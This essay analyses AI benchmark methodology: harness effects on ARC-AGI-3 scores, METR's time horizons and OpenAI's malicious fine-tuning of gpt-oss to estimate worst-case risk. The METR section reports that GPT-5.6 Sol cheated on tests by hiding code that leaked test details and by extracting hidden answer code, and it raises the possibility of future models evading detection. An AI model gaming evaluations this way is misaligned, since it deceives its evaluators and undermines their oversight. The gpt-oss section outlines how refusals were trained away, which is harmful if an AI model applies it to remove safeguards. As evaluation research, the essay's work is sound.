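OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set in July 2026, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of the result on how the official harness handled memory.

Models like Sol write private reasoning before they act. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex keep that reasoning in the conversation, so the model can build on it at the next step. The official harness discarded it after every action. Sol could still read a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in longer games Sol gradually lost the record of its earliest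 moves as well.

OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. *Compaction* replaces an overlong history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

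OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, ran the test itself and used the public games. Scores on those games are an imperfect guide to scores on the official set. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet under the official harness Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the Semi-Private set (7.8%). OpenAI also reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown. But neither setting contains any information about the games, and ARC Prize later measured a large effect in the same direction with a newer model on unpublished games.

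### Twelve runs of one model

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two conditions. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that a model's developer supplies, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with each harness at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

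| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

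The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With no private reasoning in the Provider Adapter, it scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Scores this close to 100% have little room to rise, so their flatness does not show that effort is useless once a model can remember. A harder set of games might separate the effort levels again. Small differences within the column also deserve little weight, because ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once. The 99.9% is the best of six results with a mean of 98.3%, so choosing the highest added at most a point or two.

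The table also does not separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. If the "none" setting really switches private reasoning off, there is no reasoning to retain, so something else must account for most of the 61.5-point gap in that row. Compaction is the obvious candidate, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be chance, or it may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

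The run that scored 99.9% also cost 28% less than the run that scored 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill text) and finished about 3.7 times faster. The token and speed figures leave out the games Astra failed under the Standard harness, where the savings could be different.

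In the Provider Adapter column, costs fall steadily as effort rises, although a larger thinking budget usually makes a test more expensive. This is probably because a model that plans better needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money because the model has to process the history again. The winning run cost $18,817, but all six runs in that column cost $118,336, and the six Standard runs cost $240,167. A claim about maximal performance for a given budget should therefore specify whether the budget includes the search for the best setting.

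ARC Prize also compared Astra's actions with those of about 500 members of the public. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median player is easier to beat than the second-best of ten players, which the scoring formula uses. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He does not name the harness, and the evidence for parity comes only from the Provider Adapter.

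### PRO-LONG, a harness that runs code

ARC Prize also tested Astra under a third condition, using PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a closed workspace in which to write and run programs. The harness came from an outside team that had probed the benchmark for weaknesses early on. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened on the grid. For some games it built small software libraries.

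The post gives no score for these runs. ARC Prize regards them as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The Provider Adapter lets a model keep its own earlier thoughts, whereas PRO-LONG lets it hand part of the work to a program. A maze-solving program can search thousands of routes without using any actions in the game, which a person with only a screen and buttons cannot do. PRO-LONG is therefore a good condition for measuring maximal performance when code tools are allowed, but not for comparing the model with those human players.

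### A uniform interface or the product's own settings

ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from its official results from the start because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of engineers who had built software for one kind of puzzle. The Decoder describes supporting evidence from tests with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

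A uniform interface also lets readers compare models from different companies. ARC Prize says the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and argues that a truly general system should be able to succeed with it. The Standard harness is also more transparent, because testers can read a model's notes but cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

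OpenAI replied that a plain interface is also a choice with consequences. It trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so it argues that a harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI therefore recommends that anyone comparing models use its product settings.

These positions were closer than they first looked. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, according to a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Duke result is evidence against custom harnesses but not against compaction, which contains no strategy for any game. Chollet admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential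 parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

It is less clear whether the official harness treated companies equally in July. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the lead that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held over Sol, 30.2% to 7.8%, was partly due to the difference in interfaces.

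ARC Prize's own principle gives OpenAI some support. The foundation tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine, and it treats PRO-LONG separately partly because its human players had no such tools. But those players remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize could answer that written notes serve the same purpose, but with notes alone, even at maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points below its Provider Adapter score.

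Product settings have a drawback too, because each developer would choose its own. A company could then move up the ranking by improving its summarising software without changing the model. Customers would welcome the better product, but the higher rank would mislead researchers who want to know whether the models themselves reason better.

### Standardized, deployed and best-elicited scores

The two sides disagree about how to choose the condition c in s(M, c). A *standardized score* uses the same condition for every model M. A *deployed score* uses the settings each model's developer ships in its own products. These two scores and the best-elicited score measure different things, and figures for all three have been published for GPT-5.6 on the public games.

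| Measurand | Condition | GPT-5.6, 25 public games |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized score | Official harness | 13.3% |
| Deployed score | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Best-elicited score | Custom agent | 100% |

The 100% score comes from Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), published on the website of Agno, which makes software for building agents. Bedi's agent won all 183 levels, and an official scorecard confirms the score. Bedi calls the model only "gpt-5.6", so it may not be Sol, the version OpenAI tested. The games were also public, so the score was not measured on a held-out set. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A score reached with such help may rest on knowledge of these particular games, and the Duke experiment suggests that little of that knowledge carries over to new ones.

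Of the three, the deployed score is the closest to typical performance, but the two still differ. Some developers use OpenAI's models through an older interface that the company advises against, and their programs may not keep the reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI also warns that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces. The test itself consists of puzzle games without instructions, which few people use ChatGPT to play.

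Even so, on ARC-AGI-3 the Standard condition clearly understated how well Astra performs in ordinary use. Astra's best Standard score is 37 points below its best score with the memory features of OpenAI's products, and at medium effort the gap is 60 points.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concluded that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. That is fair for developers who buy access to the bare model and build their own software around it, though they can switch on the same documented features if they know about them. It is less fair for ChatGPT subscribers, who buy an assembled system.

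### A vendor's 99.95% for Claude Opus 5

The largest claimed gain from a harness comes from a vendor, Strands Agents. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the vendor's software kit for building agents, and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. On the face of it, the harness added almost 70 points.

The two scores come from different tasks. The vendor's run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the 30.16% came from the Semi-Private games, which outsiders do not have. A proper comparison needs Opus 5's score on the same 25 games under the Standard harness, which Strands Agents does not report. Opus 5 could also have scored higher than the official figure under the official rules. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation ran ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window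 was short.

The vendor's harness also let Opus 5 search a log of the game and write and run programs, and the model produced 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that its customers use every day. But its published code includes a game log, a file of queued game moves and tools that follow the PRO-LONG design, so the harness was partly adapted to this benchmark.

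The result is still believable. Strands Agents has published its code, so others can repeat the run, and other people report similar scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 100%, 99.9% and 99.0% on the public games, the last from a run that cost $400. Another team spent $18,000 and reached 38.1%, and ARC Prize itself got only 5.2% from a general-purpose agent with memory and code tools. The leaderboard does not name the underlying models, so the spread cannot be attributed to the harnesses alone. ARC Prize does not verify these public-set scores. The 99.95% is best read as an unverified best-elicited score on public games, and it does not show that the official 30.16% was wrong.

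### 99.9% against 7.8%

The most widely repeated comparison came from the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which listed the new model at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter condition and Sol's from the Standard harness, the same kind of mismatch as in Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance". Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published an article arguing that those settings made Sol's official score misleading, but it still used that score as the baseline for Astra.

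TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. It gives the like-for-like result as 62.7% against 7.8%, with both models under the Standard harness.

ARC Prize has not published a Semi-Private score for Sol under the Provider Adapter, so a matched comparison with Astra isn't possible. A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted OpenAI as estimating on launch day that Sol would score about 30% with the harness it had used for Astra. This is a second-hand report of a company's estimate, but it is roughly in line with the July experiment. If the two settings nearly tripled Sol's 7.8%, as they did its score on the public games, it would score about 22%.

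| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both under the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 55 | 8.0 |
| Both under the Provider Adapter | 99.9% | about 30% (estimate) | about 70 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's launch table | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92 | 12.8 |

Comparing the two models on the same harness shows a very large advance in under two months, with either harness. The launch table overstates that advance because it compares the new model's high score on one harness with the old model's low score on the other.

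OpenAI's table also lists the maximum score at any effort level. That suits a company that has run every level, but Opus 5 had only one official run, at high effort. Astra's Standard score at high effort was 54.8%, although companies may define effort levels differently. The published figures also varied a little. TNW found 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists, which matches the maximum-effort run, and 99.99% in the live post. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a social media post, compared with 62.7% in ARC Prize's table.

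### What ARC Prize reports now

After Astra, ARC Prize changed its policy to recognise both harnesses, and promised to report their results separately and label each one. It still switches off code tools unless a model's published configuration includes them.

ARC Prize hasn't yet kept that promise in its public summary, *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and has no column for the harness. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, which can only be the Provider Adapter result. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has scored 96.37%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.46%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% and GPT-6.2 100.00%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on a provider adapter.

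The missing label matters most for scores between Astra's two. The summary lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested in late September, at 72.44%. Sonnet 5.5 beat Astra by almost ten points if that score came from the Standard harness, but trailed it by more than 27 if the score came from the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize caps its official evaluations at $10,000 a run, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limit the display to systems that cost less than that. The cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. Under a strict reading of those rules, ARC Prize should not have completed or displayed any of them, and a cheaper model would have had the best official score.

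The foundation's annual competition sets a much tighter budget. Entrants must submit open-source programs that run offline, which excludes commercial models such as Astra. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

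## METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluator METR estimated the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. It got 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. All three estimates came from one harness and one set of runs, whereas Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses.

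METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how much work AI systems can do without supervision. Developers and governments use its results as safety evidence, so it tries to measure something close to maximal performance.

### Tasks timed on people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, introduced METR's main measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically need for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. When the paper appeared, the best models had a horizon of under two hours, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

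METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. (For attempts of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.) The model then attempts each task six times, and software marks the results.

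Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. It can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

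A 50% success rate also averages over tasks with very different success rates. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the same revision, mostly because of the changed tasks and random noise.

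The estimates are especially uncertain near the top of the range. METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails enough of the hard tasks, and strong models now solve most of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR now regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

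A simplified calculation shows how much a few runs can change the result. Suppose the horizon depended only on those five tasks, all exactly 16 hours long, with k at 1. Six attempts at each make 30 runs. With 24 successes the horizon would be 64 hours, and three more successes would raise it to 144 hours.

Two outside analysts have tested other parts of the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in the human times. This changed the doubling time by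 less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### How evaluators look for the maximum

A time horizon, like any other score, depends on the condition c, so it can be too low because the tester did not try hard enough. To address this problem, METR published guidelines in 2024 for producing a score that reflects what a model could do after plausible further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of that improvement first.

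The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best harness available. The model then attempts a set of *development tasks*, and the evaluator reads the failures and sorts them by whether more work would remove them.

- A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly every task. The harness may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds.
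- A *real* failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A *tradeoff* is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, while one that checks less will make more mistakes.

The evaluator must remove all the spurious failures and try in good faith to remove the others. They may end this stage once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

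The evaluator then uses a separate, held-out test set. Real failures on this set count as failures. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator may fix the problem and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. The final score can therefore include successes that never happened, so it is a projection and, unlike a best-elicited score, not strictly a lower bound. METR tries to limit the evaluator's discretion by having a third party read the transcripts and by treating certain patterns as warnings. For example, a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has overfitted the harness to the development tasks.

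At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. The margin allows for what more elicitation, computing power or time might add. The guidelines do not specify how large it should be, so evaluators must judge that themselves. METR suggests checking the declaration later by asking another team to beat the score. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

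METR uses a lighter elicitation process for its time horizons. Its staff choose a harness using the development tasks, fix spurious failures, run the test set, and check whether the model had a large enough token budget. The resulting time horizons are best read as performance after moderate elicitation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work on cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual prompts, tools, harnesses and repeated attempts, as well as groups of model copies that criticise one another. A checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test tasks out of tuning, and reporting the techniques that failed. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is part science and part craft, and that what works for one model often works poorly on another.

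AISI also matches its elicitation to the attacker it is worried about. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge, and how much computing power they can buy. An amateur with a chat window and a well-funded group running many agents at once have different budgets B, so the same model has a different maximal performance for each. METR's guidelines recommend a single score that allows for moderate improvement. This is simpler, but a government learns less from it about who could reach that score.

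### What extra effort and larger budgets are worth

AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times as much computation. For example, a better harness counts as a tenfold gain if it raises a model's score to that of a model trained with ten times as much computation. This is an early result, and nobody seems to have published a newer one in the same unit. It may not apply to current reasoning models, whose default scores already include some of the gain.

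More recent evidence covers individual parts of elicitation. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, which METR attributes to the harness. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under the old software and 6.0 under the new. The gap nearly disappeared on the enlarged set of tasks, so ordinary harness changes seem to matter much less on METR's tasks than they did on ARC-AGI-3.

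Token budgets matter more, at least for cyberattacks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its own time horizons for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in that limited test suite, even with the cap. AISI said that without the cap, success rates would rise so far that it could no longer calculate a reliable horizon. The cap keeps the horizon measurable, but the published figure is too low, by an unknown amount, for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

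METR has since tried to measure the value of a larger budget directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the cheaper choice. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Extra money brought little improvement on that task, whereas extra tokens on AISI's hacking tasks would have pushed the results beyond what the scale could measure.

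### One set of runs, three answers

METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

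| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference far larger than the effect of errors in human timing. The interval for discarded runs extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

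The three rules can give different success rates for the same attempts. Suppose the model makes six attempts at a task that takes people 20 hours. Without cheating, it succeeds twice and fails once. In the other three attempts, it succeeds by cheating. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure (two of six), 67% if METR discards the cheating runs (two of three), and 83% if cheating counts as success (five of six). If it had succeeded by cheating in all six, the three rules would give 0%, no result and 100%, respectively.

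Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. But the resulting figure mixes the model's ability with its tendency to take shortcuts, much as daily output in a job mixes ability with motivation. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets the same zero as one that could not solve it. METR also believes that the harness prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so a firmer instruction against shortcuts might have changed the 11.3 hours without any change in ability.

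Discarding those runs comes closer to measuring ability, since only honest attempts remain. But it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The remaining runs may also be a biased sample. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the discarded runs were mostly on tasks it would have failed, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. If it cheated whenever a loophole was easy to find, the bias could be small.

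Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. A security tester might care a great deal about that ability, but it is unrelated to how long the tasks take humans. A task that would take a programmer 20 hours may have a loophole that takes five minutes to exploit, so the task's length no longer measures how hard it was for the model.

If METR caught every case of cheating, Sol's honest success rate on any one task must lie between the rate when all cheating runs count as failures and the rate when they all count as successes. Sol's honest time horizon on this harness is therefore roughly between 11.3 and 270 hours, a range too wide to be of much use. Undetected cheating would raise all three estimates, including the lowest. METR searches for cheating with language models, keyword searches and several human reviewers, and it reported in February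 that it had improved its automated monitors (METR, 2026).

METR's 2024 guidelines do not settle which rule is right. If the model cheats out of a bad habit that a little training would remove, the failure looks spurious, and an evaluator may count the run as a success or repeat it after a fix. If the model cheats because it cannot do the work, the failure is real and should stand. An evaluator can rarely tell from the cheating alone which of these is true. For the opposite error, an undeserved success, the guidelines suggest repairing the faulty task and running it again. That would have replaced some of the lost data, but METR reported no repaired re-run for Sol.

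Sol was probably not the first model whose time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that METR gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under its usual rule and 13 hours with exploits included. If those figures are right, the treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3, a tenth of the factor for Sol.

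### What METR concluded without a number

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. They depend too heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and two of them are far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure. Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, has an upper limit of 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the 11.3-hour estimate with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

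METR still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, that it would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which was about to sell the model. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

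METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A model that hid its cheating well would also make the measurement unreliable, because METR would get a single time horizon with no sign that it was wrong.

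### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since revised its tests. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful.

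The reported changes include longer tasks, which should raise the 16-hour ceiling, and human judging, which leaves no hidden test file for a model to steal. Evaluators will still have to choose between the three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheats if a suite includes automatically marked tasks.

Even a horizon free of cheating would not measure typical performance. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some idea of the difference. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a horizon of 11.3 hours and k at 1, the curve would predict about 79% for a three-hour task.

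The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and some of the work presumably ran on models newer than Sol. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that METR's chart badly misleads people about current abilities. That is too harsh on METR, which has said from early on that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's full day of work. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the horizon as a forecast of what an AI will do at work.

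## How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

GPT-5.6 Sol runs on OpenAI's servers, so if an estimate of its abilities turns out too low, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025 as *open-weight* models that anyone can download, run without supervision and train further. The larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

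The default behaviour of an open-weight model is a poor guide to the harm it could do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can change that behaviour by modifying them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways to do so, including fine-tuning that undoes the safety training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that can withstand thousands of steps of retraining.

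OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the default version of gpt-oss-120b was below the level OpenAI's safety policy calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to that level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

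### Training a model to be dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They mainly used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

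In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same. Developers call a model like this *helpful-only*.

The second stage differed by subject. For biology, the model practised answering questions while searching the web, and it got extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, its weakest skill in early experiments. For cybersecurity, it practised at a computer terminal on 264 *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a player typically breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The team held back professional-level exercises for testing and blocked websites that published solutions.

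Wallace and colleagues described the attacker they were imitating as having technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but being unable to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers had one advantage over nearly any such attacker because they used OpenAI's own training software.

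OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a score below o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below High too. The open-weight models showed what capabilities attackers could already get by downloading a model.

### What the extra training changed

Wallace and colleagues give most of their scores only in charts. The model scores in the table come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary, so they are approximate. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

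| Biology test | Released model | After malicious fine-tuning | o3, helpful-only | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | 0% | 71.5% | 72.0% | about 20% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 80% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 26.5% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 54% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 36.4% |

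In the paper's text, the fine-tuned model is one point ahead of o3 on the multiple-choice test, but in the model card o3 is ahead. The fine-tuned model is behind o3 on the other three tests.

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. After the first stage of training alone it scored 62.5%, so most of the 71.5-point gain came from removing refusals. On the two protocol tests, all the training together added less than three points, which may be noise. Under METR's guidelines, the refusals were spurious failures and the protocol errors were mostly real ones. If a developer had published only the default scores, they would have been close to the model's best measured performance on the protocol tests but far below it on the long questions.

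Fine-tuning made less difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, so the first stage had no refusals to remove, and web browsing didn't help the fine-tuned model much. Its score on professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, to three points below o3's. The team also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, and no model completed any of them without hints. (The model card says hints didn't help either, while the paper implies that they did.) Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as giving up on a promising approach or wasting time on slow commands.

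Wallace and colleagues then asked what persistence would buy. Their cybersecurity score counts an exercise as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, and they fitted a curve to predict the result of more attempts:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for the tendency of attempts at the same exercise to fail together. If p is 10% and the attempts are independent, α is 1 and 12 attempts give a 72% chance of success. If α is 0.5, 12 attempts give a 31% chance and 100 attempts give 65%. From the fitted curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

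Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the attacker. Someone searching downloaded code for weaknesses can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but someone who failed that often while attacking a live system would probably set off alarms.

The comparison with other open models also favoured gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the released model's level. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models and mostly ran them without web browsing, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out before gpt-oss was released, were competitive with it.

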